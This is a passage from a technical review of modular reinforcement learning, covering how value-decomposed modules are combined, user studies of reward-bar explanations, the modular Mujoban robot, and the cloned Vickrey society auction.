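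Laroche and colleagues instead propose empathic planning, in which each module evaluates the joint policy without its exploratory moves. They compare it with egocentric planning and with agnostic planning, in which each module computes its values as if all later actions were random. Agnostic values add up correctly because they contain averages and no maxima. The Hybrid Reward Architecture, an agent from 2017, used agnostic planning to play Ms. Pac-Man, which it split into hundreds of subtasks with their own value functions. Laroche and colleagues report that it beat the game, which they describe as one of the hardest on the Atari.

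The researchers tested the three methods on Pac-Boy, a smaller game with up to 75 fruits and two ghosts that move at random. The agent gains 1 point for each fruit and loses 10 for touching a ghost. The game has about 10²⁸ states, far too many for a single table. Egocentric modules got stuck when the discount was high. With a low discount they scored well, but became very unstable once the researchers added noise. Agnostic modules did badly at collecting fruit near ghosts, since an agent that moves at random near a ghost is quite likely to hit it. Empathic modules scored well and coped with noise, even though their limited view of the game meant they were not guaranteed to converge.

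The choice of method also changes what a person can learn from a module. Suppose a display shows a food value of 0.8. Under egocentric learning, this is the food the agent could get if it pursued only food, whereas under Q-decomposition it is the food the agent can expect to get. Both values help determine the action, but only the second is a forecast. Someone who reads the first as a forecast would expect the motionless agent to be collecting goals.

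### When the modules use different scales

Q-decomposition assumes that a reward of 1 means the same thing in every module. This is reasonable if one team writes all the rewards, but not if a programmer downloads a wolf-avoiding module and adds it to a food-finding one. In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, Simpkins (2017) works through an example in which the wolf and the food are both to the rabbit's right, with the wolf between the rabbit and the food.

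| | Move right | Move left |
|---|---|---|
| Food module | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| Wolf module | −0.4 | 0.95 |
| Sum | 0.4 | 1.57 |
| Sum after multiplying the food rewards by 10 | 7.6 | 7.15 |

With the original rewards, the rabbit runs away. If the food module's author had given 10 points for food instead of 1, and scaled the hunger penalty to match, the rabbit would walk into the wolf, even though the food module by itself would behave the same way on either scale.

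Voting solves this problem, because a module's vote doesn't depend on the size of its numbers. But it discards useful information along with the arbitrary scale. If two modules slightly favour moving right and a third predicts that the wolf will kill the rabbit there, a majority vote sends the rabbit right. Voting can also fail in the corridor example, because once the agent steps towards one goal, the modules for the other two outvote that goal's module and send the agent back.

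### The argument from Arrow's theorem

In 2006, Bhat, Isbell and Mateas argued that the search for a perfect way to combine independent modules is hopeless. They treated the agent as a society in which the modules are voters and the actions are candidates, and applied the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting systems. As Simpkins and Isbell present the argument, an ideal arbitrator, the component that chooses the action, should meet five conditions:

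- **Universality:** it works for any possible set of modules.
- **Unanimity:** if every module ranks action A highest, the agent takes A.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the choice between A and B depends only on how the modules compare A with B, not on some other action C.
- **Scale invariance:** multiplying one module's Q-values by a positive constant never changes the choice.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single module always gets its way.

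If there are at least three actions, no arbitrator can meet all five. Even the rabbit, with its four moves, has too many.

The main difficulty is that scale invariance leaves the arbitrator with little more than each module's ranking of the actions, and rankings can conflict in a circle. Suppose one module ranks left above right above up, another ranks right above up above left, and a third ranks up above left above right. Two of the three rank left above right, two rank right above up, and two rank up above left, so whichever action the agent takes, two modules rank the same alternative higher.

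Multiplying the Q-values instead of adding them preserves the order of actions when one module's values are scaled by 10, because every action's product becomes ten times as large. But it fails when values can be negative, as they often are near a wolf. An action with a Q-value of −2 in each of two modules would get a product of 4.

Every practical method gives up at least one of the conditions:

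| Method | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|
| Add the Q-values | Scale invariance |
| Majority vote between each pair of actions | Universality, because some sets of modules produce a circle |
| Give each action points for its rank in each module | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Let one designated module decide | Non-dictatorship |

Adding the values is a good choice when the reward scales are comparable. If all the rewards are points in the same game, the rules already set how many fruits a collision is worth, so the arbitrator's choices don't need to stay the same when one module's rewards are rescaled. The theorem rules out a general arbitrator that works for any modules without information about how much each one matters, but it doesn't show that a particular agent whose modules were designed to work together will choose badly.

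### Learning which module to follow

Bhat and colleagues suggested giving up non-dictatorship and appointing a "benevolent dictator", but didn't specify how it should decide. In Simpkins and Isbell's algorithm, Arbi-Q, the dictator is an arbitrator that learns by reinforcement. In each state, the arbitrator picks a module, and the agent takes the action with the highest value for that module. The arbitrator learns from a global reward, which its designer writes separately from the modules' own rewards. For the rabbit, the global reward is 1 for finding food, 0 for meeting the wolf, and 0.5 for any other step.

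To simulate a module written by someone else, Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10. An agent that added its modules' Sarsa values then scored lower than before. Arbi-Q did as well as it had with the original rewards, and about as well as the additive agent had with comparable rewards. This robustness almost follows from the design, since rescaling a module's rewards doesn't change which action has the highest value in that module. The comparison also slightly favoured Arbi-Q, because its global reward was the same as the score used to judge both agents.

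The global reward determines how the arbitrator trades food against danger, so someone still has to choose that trade-off. Arbi-Q only moves the choice out of the modules and into the global reward. It can also lose much of the benefit of smaller state spaces. If the arbitrator needs the full state, its table has 31,250 entries (15,625 states times two modules), which is half the 62,500 that an ordinary learner with four moves would need.

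*Developmental Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Xue and Alexandre, 2022) points out that Arbi-Q is also limited by always taking its action from a single module. Suppose one module values left at 10, up at 9 and right at 0, while another values right at 10, up at 9 and left at 0. Going up is a good compromise, with a total value of 18 against 10 for left or right, but Arbi-Q will never choose it because neither module ranks it first.

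Later systems therefore often blend the modules' recommendations. Wolf and Musolesi (2023), in *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning*, combined several kinds of module, including written rules, trained skills and a database of past episodes. One rule sets the probability of moving forward to 0 if there is lava ahead. They compared a selector that picks one module at each step with one that takes a weighted average of the modules' action probabilities. The averaging version learned more efficiently than the baselines in all four environments, while picking one module made training noisier.

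Blending makes the agent less transparent. When an arbitrator picks a single module, a display that reads "avoiding the wolf" correctly identifies the source of the action. With a weighted average, the action may be one that no module ranked first, and a person would need to see all the weights and recommendations to understand it. Even when the arbitrator picks a single module, the display doesn't show why. That choice depends on the arbitrator's own Q-values, which predict only the total score.

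### An agent with competing bodily needs

Most of these designs try to prevent conflicts between modules from doing harm. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* that conflict can also be useful. Their agent moves around a grid with a different resource concentrated in each corner. It has four internal levels, comparable to hydration or blood sugar, and each falls slowly unless the agent is near the right resource. The levels start at 0.5, and the agent's goal is to keep each one at 5. The agent sees its own four levels and the resources in a 3-by-3 area around it, and it learns over a single lifetime of 30,000 steps.

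The researchers compared a single DQN with a modular agent made of four smaller DQNs, one per need. Both agents had about 1.09 million trainable parameters and received the same inputs. The single DQN's reward was the reduction in an overall measure of need, while each module's reward depended only on the level of its own need. The modular agent added up the four DQNs' Q-values for each action and usually took the action with the highest total.

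Both agents began by taking random actions, and the researchers varied how long this phase lasted, from one step to 10,000. The single DQN did better when this phase was longer. The modular agent matched or beat the best single DQNs after only one step of it, with 1% random actions from then on. It also stabilised its levels sooner.

Dulberg and colleagues explain this by proposing that "exploitation from the perspective of one module is exploration from the perspective of another". When the agent is short of water, the water module's values take it to the water corner, and the other three modules learn about places their own values would not have led the agent to. As the water level recovers, another need takes over and the agent moves on. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it as a hypothesis in their 2022 paper. One could test it directly by training the single DQN on the modular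 agent's experience, as Nachum and colleagues did with their shadow agent, and seeing whether the difference disappears.

Halfway through training in a second experiment, the researchers fixed one of the levels at 20, a value neither agent had seen before. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, but the single DQN's were badly disturbed and didn't clearly recover.

The reward formula may explain part of this result. The single DQN's measure of need adds up the fourth powers of the four deviations from the target and takes the square root. If one level is off by 1 and the rest are on target, correcting it reduces the measure from 1 to 0, for a reward of 1. But if another level is stuck at 20, a deviation of 15, the same correction reduces the measure only from 225.002 to 225, for a reward of about 0.002. The module responsible for the corrected level would still receive 1. The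 single DQN may therefore have struggled because its reward had almost vanished. A single network trained on the sum of the four modules' rewards would be a fairer comparison.

The modular agent also seems prone to the standing-still problem, because it starts in the middle of the grid with resources in the corners, and each of its modules is an ordinary DQN that learns as if it alone will choose the later actions. The discount factor may have prevented this. Dulberg and colleagues used 0.5 for both agents because it worked best for the single DQN, and in the corridor example the agent starts to move once the discount factor drops below 0.5. Their results don't show how the modular agent would do in a task that needs a longer horizon.

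The later journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), tested modular agents in a wider variety of environments. They again explored without being made to and adapted to changes, and their levels stayed stable as the number of competing needs grew. The paper's analysis attributes the adaptation and stability partly to exploration and partly to more efficient representations, since each network has to learn only what matters for one need.

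## Reward-decomposition explanations tested on people

An agent with one value function per reward already computes how much it expects from each type of reward, so a designer can draw those values as bars. The user sees one bar per reward type for every action, and the agent takes the action whose bars have the highest total. Splitting the reward by type is the usual way to explain an action by its expected rewards, and eight of the ten such works listed in Saulières's survey do it. Researchers have also tested the bars on more than 500 people, whereas only 55 of the survey's 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning include a user study.

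### Reading the bars

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, trained a robot arm to pick up cubes, but not bowls, in a set order of colours. Blue cubes come before red ones. Each action is a point in the camera image at which to grasp, and the agent has one network for colour and one for shape. In one scene, they produced these values:

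| Where to grasp | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen point, on a blue cube | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| Another point, on a blue cube | 0.577 | 0.426 | 1.003 |
| A point on a red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

The totals for the first two points are nearly equal. The second point is ahead by 0.020 on colour, but the first is ahead by 0.090 on shape, so it has the higher total and is chosen. From the totals alone, a user couldn't tell that the two rewards favoured different points. The red cube has the best shape value of the three, 0.229 above the chosen point's, but it loses because its colour value is 0.540 lower.

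Designers often plot these differences directly because they explain why the agent chose one action over another. Their signs are easy to get wrong. Lu and colleagues also gave the values to a language model to answer users' questions, and in their printed example the shape difference between the first two points is −0.09 instead of +0.09. Anyone relying on that number would conclude that the robot had chosen a point that was worse on both colour and shape.

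The bars also depend on what counts as an action. If several objects lie to the left of a robot's gripper, the bars for "move left" don't show which one it will pick up. Lu and colleagues avoid this by explaining whole grasps instead of single movements.

### A strategy game with four kinds of explanation

Anderson and colleagues built their own strategy game because commercial ones offer so many actions that participants would have paid attention to different decisions. At each decision, the agent must attack one of four quadrants of a map. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its allies are damaged. Each of the six reward types, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to towns or cities, has its own network.

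None of the 124 participants were computer science majors or had taken an AI course, but 78% had played at least ten hours of similar games. One group saw only the game, and the other three also saw reward bars, saliency maps, or both. To make the maps, the researchers altered one property of an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how much each bar changed.

Each participant worked through 14 decisions in a two-hour session. For each decision, they predicted what the agent would attack before seeing its choice and the explanation, so the predictions tested whether earlier explanations helped in a new situation. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions to measure each person's mental model. Each of four basic concepts was worth 25%, with small bonuses for correct details and small deductions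 for errors.

Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who saw bars, with or without saliency maps, scored higher than people who did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for maps was not significant (p = 0.086). The bars may have contributed more than the maps, but with about 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of either one alone.

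The descriptions also show what people learned from the bars. Of the 46 participants who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen bars. All eight participants who noticed that the agent exaggerated its predictions of damage to its own side had also seen them. This is good evidence that bars can expose a fault that is invisible in the agent's behaviour. However, about half the participants saw bars, and most of them missed the fault.

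The accuracy of participants' predictions varied greatly between decisions and didn't improve over the session. At four of the decisions, at least 75% of the group without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to help. At three others, that group did best and the group with both explanations, which had described the agent best, did worst. In one of these, a participant without explanations correctly picked the enemy object with the lowest health, while some of those with both tried to take everything they had seen into account. "It was confusing all around," one of them wrote. At every decision, seeing both explanations added more time than the sum of what bars and maps each added alone. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together.

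### Adding summaries and alternative outcomes

Bars explain one decision at a time, so it matters which decisions a person sees. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) combined the bars with a policy summary, a selection of moments from an agent's play. Their selection method, HIGHLIGHTS, picks moments when the available actions have very different Q-values, so the choice matters a lot. Participants saw either these moments or randomly sampled ones, presented either as still images with bars or as short videos without bars.

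The researchers ran the study in a highway simulation, with 127 people after exclusions, and in Ms. Pac-Man, with 159. They trained agents with different priorities. One driving agent, for example, received a reward of 8 for being in the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up. Participants compared two reward types at a time and judged which one the agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent.

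Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both environments, whether people saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or at random. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Ms. Pac-Man and only without bars. Adding it to bars made no significant difference overall, though it may help when two priorities are close. For a driving agent that received a reward of 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people were right 55% of the time with bars and HIGHLIGHTS and 44% with bars and random moments. The confidence intervals for these two results overlap, so the difference is only suggestive. Without bars, people were right 26% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS and 18% with random moments.

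Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have suited the bars too well. They asked participants which type of reward mattered most to the agent, and the bars come close to displaying the answer. In Ms. Pac-Man, they also used the agents' Q-values to help determine the correct answers. The results show that people without technical training can read the bars and generalise from a handful of them, but they are weaker evidence that people can then predict what the agent will do.

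They also checked whether splitting the reward made the agent worse. Their agents use one network with shared layers and a separate output branch, or head, for each reward type. In the highway simulation, they compared this design with an ordinary network with a single output for the total reward, scaling the rewards to make the two comparable. Both designs earned average rewards in the same range. This is reassuring, but it is a basic check in one simple environment.

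Septon and colleagues updated each head separately, so their bars seem to show egocentric values. These values determine the agent's choice but do not reliably predict the rewards it will collect.

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, showed people what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Their method, COViz, makes the agent take its second-best action and then return to its normal policy. In the highway simulation, a red rectangle separates from the agent's green car and follows the alternative route for seven steps.

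Participants again judged the priorities of three driving agents, after watching four scenes of each. In the first study, each of the 115 participants who remained after exclusions saw one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw bars, COViz and both together, each with a different agent.

| What participants saw | Correct, first study | Correct, second study | Satisfaction out of 7, first study |
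|---|---|---|---|
| Summary videos only | 31% | Not tested | 5.4 |
| COViz | 42% | 40% | 4.9 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% | 5.06 |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% | 5.29 |

In the two studies, the combination beat bars alone by 19 and 15 percentage points, and COViz alone by 22 and 23. All four differences were significant, but the differences between bars and COViz were not. In the second study, participants always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped, but the first study did not have this problem and gave almost the same result.

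Amitai and colleagues argue that the two methods complement each other, because bars help explain why the agent chose an action and COViz shows what would have happened otherwise. The extra bars in the combination could also explain the result. People who saw only bars got them for the chosen action, whereas people who saw the combination also got them for the second-best action. As the cube example shows, comparing two sets of bars can be much more informative than seeing one. Measuring the videos' contribution would require another group that saw both sets of bars and no videos.

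### Satisfaction and understanding

In the first COViz study, the least accurate group gave the highest satisfaction ratings, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant. In the second study, 53% of participants ranked the combination last, even though it had produced the most correct answers. Septon and colleagues likewise found that bars made people more accurate than HIGHLIGHTS videos did, but no more satisfied.

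Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should mainly measure what an explanation enables people to do. For people who debug agents, they propose several tests:

- **Next action:** predict what the agent will do next. This is easy to check, but a single action may reveal little about a plan that takes thousands.
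- **Goal:** pick the agent's overall goal from a list. Researchers have to train several agents with different rewards to run this test.
- **Subgoal:** predict what the agent will try to achieve over the next few actions. The difficulty is that nobody has an agreed way to establish an agent's true subgoal.
- **Counterfactual:** identify a change in the situation that would make the agent act differently.

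When people work alongside an agent, researchers can measure the team's performance and how often its members interfere with each other. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that gets no explanation, as Anderson and colleagues did. Self-reports are still useful for checking whether people's confidence matches their accuracy, because an explanation that makes people confident in wrong answers may be worse than no explanation.

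The subgoal test should be easier with a hierarchical agent such as h-DQN, which stores its current subgoal, provided the lower level follows that subgoal.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, ran the goal test with 100 people. They trained four DQN agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, one rewarded for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. Participants saw an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent was trained for, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

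| Explanation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The reward forecast is the closest of these to reward bars, but it splits expected reward by time rather than by type. It helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life, whose goal people identified 50.5% of the time. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the sign. For the other three agents, accuracy was close to chance. People would probably do much better with bars labelled "dots" and "ghosts", but partly because the labels nearly state the goal.

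Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. When they saw a sentence describing the next action and felt very confident, they were right only 21% of the time. They rated their understanding of these sentences at 3.50 out of 5 on average, close to the 3.56 they gave the training videos, although their accuracy differed by 24 percentage points between the two.

### What the bars leave out

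Reward bars show how much of each reward the agent expects, but not which observations led to that expectation. A long bar for enemy damage, for example, doesn't show whether the agent is responding to an object's size, its health or something else. At one decision in the strategy game, every participant who had seen bars without saliency maps predicted the agent's choice wrongly. Anderson and colleagues suggest that they needed the maps to see how heavily the agent weighed its own health.

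The bars also reflect any errors in the value estimates, such as the strategy-game agent's exaggerated predictions of harm to its allies. Seeing these errors would help an engineer looking for faults, but a user who took the bars as a forecast would expect attacks on allies that never came.

Someone also has to divide the reward into meaningful types. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model for this, which receives the code of an existing reward function and returns separate, named components. This could allow reward bars for agents with a single reward. However, if the components don't add up to the original reward, the bars will explain the agent's choices using a different goal from the one it had.

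### Explanations from world models and subgoals

Researchers have tested explanations from other kinds of module much less. One exception is *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a world model can help people find the cause of a failure. The researchers added a reverse world model to DreamerV3. This model trains on the agent's experience in reverse order and learns to predict the previous state from the current one and the action in between. If a user expected a different action, the reverse model generates a picture of what the surroundings should have looked like for the agent to take it.

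Seventy people watched agents fail to make coffee in a simulated world with strange recipes. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object, and participants had to pick the correct combination of object and problem from 16 options. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 people also saw the generated pictures. Those 37 identified 64.9% of the causes, compared with 26.5% for the others, and took about the same time. They also reported more satisfaction, more trust and a lower workload.

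The effect is large, but the researchers deliberately trained brittle agents in a layout that never changed. The generated pictures probably resembled that layout, so participants could find the fault by comparing two images. This may be harder with an agent trained in many environments. It is also unclear whether the extra trust was a benefit, since the agents had failed in every scenario. Singh and colleagues hope people could use the pictures to change an agent's surroundings so that it succeeds, but they did not test this.

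Two studies examine explanations for people who teach robots. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), participants gave corrective demonstrations to a real robot arm whose learned reward didn't properly cover something, such as the position of a person or a laptop, and the explanations named what was missing. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses similar explanations when the robot asks people which of its movements they prefer, and measures how well the robot recovers the intended reward from ten answers. That is a demanding test, because the explanation has to improve what people teach. But the explanations describe gaps in the robot's reward, not how modules combine to choose an action.

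There is even less evidence about subgoals. The most relevant experiment is in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (2022), where participants played games with a system that recommended moves, some of them bad. People who also saw the subgoal behind each recommendation avoided more of the bad ones than people who saw the move alone, or the move with a chain of causal links. They also completed the task more efficiently and learned more about it. This suggests that subgoals can help people catch mistakes, but the participants made the moves themselves, which is a different task from watching a reinforcement-learning agent pursue its own subgoals.

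Qian and colleagues had participants rate hierarchical agents without giving them any explanations of the agents. There is hardly any evidence on whether seeing the current subgoal helps people predict what agents such as h-DQN and Director will do. An experiment could test this using an agent with both subgoals and separate reward values, like the one built by Rietz and colleagues. One group would see bars showing the reward values, another would see the bars and the current subgoal, and both would predict the agent's next ten moves.

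## Mujoban and the cloned Vickrey society: keeping modules independent

Director's parts all train at the same time, so each one keeps changing while the others learn from it. In *Beyond Tabula-Rasa*, Karkus, Mirza and colleagues (2020) instead built a simulated robot whose modules have fixed jobs, and trained those modules mostly one at a time. In *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) asked more generally when a learning algorithm can change one decision without disturbing the others. Using separate networks is only part of the answer.

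### Sokoban with a robot

In the puzzle Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level unsolvable. Mirza, Jaegle and colleagues turned Sokoban levels into 3D mazes in a physics simulator and called the result Mujoban (*Physically Embedded Planning Problems*, 2020). A ball-shaped robot rolls through the maze and pushes the boxes with its body. Solving a level earns 10 points. Each box pushed onto a target earns 1 point, which the robot loses if it pushes the box off again.

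The simulator doesn't enforce Sokoban's rules exactly. Mirza and colleagues saw robots drag a stuck box out of a corner by rubbing against it, or push several boxes at once, so they made a harder version with small pegs in the floor that stop boxes from moving diagonally.

Mujoban, which combines Sokoban with rolling a ball from one square to the next, is much harder than either task alone. Undivided agents can solve over 90% of the hardest levels of ordinary Sokoban, and rolling the ball isn't especially difficult. But with pegs in place, a standard undivided agent solved only 9.4% of the hardest Mujoban levels, even with a camera view from above.

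### Perception, planner and controller

The robot built by Karkus and colleagues has no view from above. It receives images from a camera on its body, readings from its body sensors, and its own position. It plays as follows:

1. The perception module combines the images so far into a map, a 10-by-10 grid that marks the walls, boxes, targets and robot.
2. The planner takes the map and picks one of five instructions: north, east, south, west or stay.
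3. The controller takes the instruction, the camera image and the sensor readings, and sets the forces on the robot's motors 20 times a second.
4. When the controller predicts that it has completed the instruction, the planner picks another one from the updated map.

The planner is a network trained by reinforcement learning, with a structure that suits grid puzzles. Despite its name, it doesn't search through possible futures. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines whether such networks plan internally. One advantage over a search program is that the planner still gives an instruction when the map is wrong. If the map is missing a target, the puzzle it shows may have no solution for a search to find.

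The controller trained first, on random instructions. It earned 4 points for completing an instruction and lost 5 if it didn't finish within six seconds. An instruction counted as complete only if the robot was near the centre of the right square and any box it had pushed was near the centre of the next one. Karkus and colleagues found that careful objectives like this made a large difference, because a box left slightly out of line could catch on a peg when the robot later pushed it from another side.

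The planner trained next. The finished controller carried out the planner's instructions and the simulator supplied the correct map, so the planning task closely resembled ordinary Sokoban. The perception module trained last, using correct maps as labels.

The separation was incomplete, because the part of the controller that predicts when an instruction is finished was trained together with the perception module and shares its image-processing layers.

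### How much the division helped

The table shows the share of levels solved. Hard levels have four boxes, medium levels three and easy levels one.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 90.2% | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| Undivided, best result on hard levels | 51.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Undivided, trained only on easy levels | 99.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Undivided, with a view from above | 100% | 51.0% | 27.9% |
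| Undivided, with a view from above, the correct map and extra rewards | 100% | 88.7% | 77.0% |
| Modular, with the correct map | 100% | 90.0% | 81.8% |

With the same camera view, the modular agent solved 78.7% of the hard levels and the undivided agents almost none. However, the modular agent had much more guidance during training, since it learned from correct maps and earned a reward for every completed instruction. Some undivided agents used the true positions of the boxes during training, but only to improve their value estimates.

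The agent in the fifth row suggests how much this kind of teaching matters. It is a single network, but it received the correct map and small rewards for reaching neighbouring squares, and it came within five percentage points of the modular agent with the correct map. The two used different learning algorithms and camera views, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, much of the gain seems to come from knowing how the puzzle is structured, and dividing the agent was a convenient way to build in that knowledge.

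The division also let the researchers reuse a module. Karkus and colleagues replaced the ball with a four-legged robot, the "ant", and trained a new controller for it, but kept the planner trained with the ball. With the correct map, the ant solved 73.7% of the hard levels, compared with 81.8% for the ball. The ant's maze was three times the size, and it had twice as long per level.

### Locating a fault

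Since the map and the instructions have fixed meanings, researchers can replace a module with a source of correct answers and see how much the score improves. When Karkus and colleagues supplied expert instructions, the controller solved 94.3% of the hard levels. With the learned planner and a correct map, the success rate was 81.8%, and with learned perception as well, it was 78.7%. The learned planner therefore lowered the success rate by 12.5 percentage points, and learned perception lowered it by only 3.1 more.

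On easy levels, by contrast, the robot solved every level with a correct map but only 90.2% with its own, so perception accounts for all of the failures. Perhaps small mazes looked unfamiliar to the perception module, since every module trained only on hard levels. An engineer who wanted to improve the robot on small mazes would know to start with perception, whereas a single success rate for an undivided agent would not show which part to improve.

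The researchers could also attribute individual failures to modules. Sometimes a wrong map led to a push that the robot couldn't undo, the planner failed to solve the puzzle, or a peg blocked a box. The last kind of failure is harder to trace because the controller usually made the mistake several instructions earlier, when it left the box out of line.

The map is readable, since anyone can compare it with the maze. It is also faithful almost by design, because the planner receives nothing else and keeps no memory of earlier steps, so its choice can depend only on the map. But the reason a particular map leads to "north" is still hidden in the planner's network. Karkus and colleagues argue that interpretable modules let researchers make better-informed changes to a design. Their evidence is their own experience of building the robot, and they didn't test whether other people could diagnose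 it.

### The risk of a wrong division

Karkus and colleagues warn that a badly chosen division can make learning less efficient and "may even prevent the agent from finding the optimal solution".

In Mujoban, the undivided agent with the correct map learned to recover boxes stuck against a wall. The modular robot's planner can't command this, because none of its five instructions means "drag the box towards you". The restriction was useful here because it kept the robot closer to the rules of Sokoban. In a real warehouse, dragging the box might be the best action, but the planner could never choose it, however long it trained.

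They suggest making modules as general as possible. For tasks that are harder to divide, such as assembling furniture, they propose training the modules separately and then fine-tuning them together on the final task. Fine-tuning could correct a designer's wrong assumptions, but it could also undo some of the transparency, because "north" may stop meaning north if the only remaining reward is for finishing the task.

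### When can learning change one decision alone?

Fine-tuning modules together is one case of the problem that Chang and colleagues studied in 2021. *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* (2022), a survey of continual learning, describes their paper as perhaps the only study of modularity in reinforcement learning at a fundamental level.

In their example, Colette heats the tortillas in a kitchen, Remy adds the meat and Alfredo wraps the burritos. If the meat makes customers ill, Remy should switch to something else. Colette and Alfredo should carry on as before, because the complaints have nothing to do with their work.

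The modules in this theory are much smaller than Mujoban's. Each available action has its own decision mechanism, the function that calculates that action's Q-value or probability. A learning algorithm is modular, in their sense, if it can modify one decision mechanism without also having to modify the others. This requires the mechanisms to be separate to begin with, so they can't share weights. It also requires the learning signals, meaning the adjustments that the algorithm calculates for each decision, to be independent:

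I(δ₁, …, δ_T | x, f) = 0

Here δ₁ to δ_T are the learning signals for the decisions at steps 1 to T, x is the record of what happened, and f stands for the current decision mechanisms. I measures how much shorter a description of the signals becomes if one describes them together instead of separately. The condition therefore means that, for someone who already knows x and f, learning one signal reveals nothing further about another. (Strictly, I only has to be zero up to a constant.)

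No program can calculate I in general, because that would require finding the shortest possible description of any data. Chang and colleagues replace it with the modularity criterion, a test that needs no training runs. A researcher draws a diagram of every calculation in the learning step, and the algorithm fails if any intermediate result feeds into more than one learning signal.

Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, all fail to keep the actions' learning signals independent. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the algorithm gives each action a positive score and divides it by the sum of the scores. Every action's learning signal therefore depends on that sum. Suppose three actions have scores of 2, 1 and 1, and therefore probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. If training doubles the first score, the probabilities become 67%, 17% and 17%, although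 nothing has been learned about the other two actions. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, has this problem.

Methods that learn from several steps of reward at once fail for a different reason. Suppose an agent has learned that taking actions A, B and C in order earns a reward of 1, and it values each action at 1 (ignoring discounting). The task then changes so that C ends the episode with no reward. The table shows the error each method calculates after the next attempt.

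| Learning method | Error for A | Error for B | Error for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the total reward of the episode | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Uses one reward and the next state's value | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The total reward is 0, so a method that uses it lowers the values of all three actions, although A and B were still correct. A single-step method such as Q-learning compares A's value only with the best value available one step later, which is still 1, so A's value doesn't change. B's value stays the same for the same reason, and only C's value falls.

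This protection holds within one update. After C's value falls, B's next target may fall too, unless the agent has found a replacement for C by then. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms don't stay independent over many updates.

Single-step methods also require a sequence of states without cycles. If two steps lead to the same state, both learning signals depend on that state's estimated value, which then counts as a shared intermediate result.

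Tabular Q-learning and Sarsa meet the criterion as long as there are no cycles. DQN's learning signals meet it too, but its actions share a network, so DQN isn't modular. Rainbow also has a shared network, and it uses three-step targets. But multi-step learning was one of the two extensions whose removal hurt Rainbow's performance most, and CURIOUS learned faster with one network than with several. Keeping modules independent can therefore slow learning considerably.

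### The cloned Vickrey society

The only algorithm Chang and colleagues knew of that was modular when using neural networks came from an earlier paper, *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020). It replaces the agent's single policy with an auction. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) traces this much older idea to John Holland's "bucket brigade", in which simple rules bid against one another, and to Eric Baum's Hayek machine, in which small programs buy and sell the right to act.

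In the cloned Vickrey society, every action has its own bidder, a small neural network. At each step:

1. Every bidder receives the current state and makes a bid.
2. The highest bidder wins, and the agent takes that bidder's action.
3. The winner pays the second-highest bid, as in the auction design named after the economist William Vickrey.
4. The winner collects any reward from the environment, plus the discounted winning bid at the next step.

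The winner's profit is therefore

profit = r + γ × (highest bid at the next state) − (second-highest bid now)

Suppose there is no immediate reward, γ is 0.9 and the highest bid at the next state will be 0.8. Winning is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the best rival bid is 0.5, a bid of 0.72 wins and makes a profit of 0.22, and bidding more wouldn't change the price. If the best rival bid is 0.75, outbidding it would lose 0.03. Bidding exactly what winning is worth is therefore optimal whatever the others bid. That amount is also the target Q-learning would use, so honest bids are Q-values.

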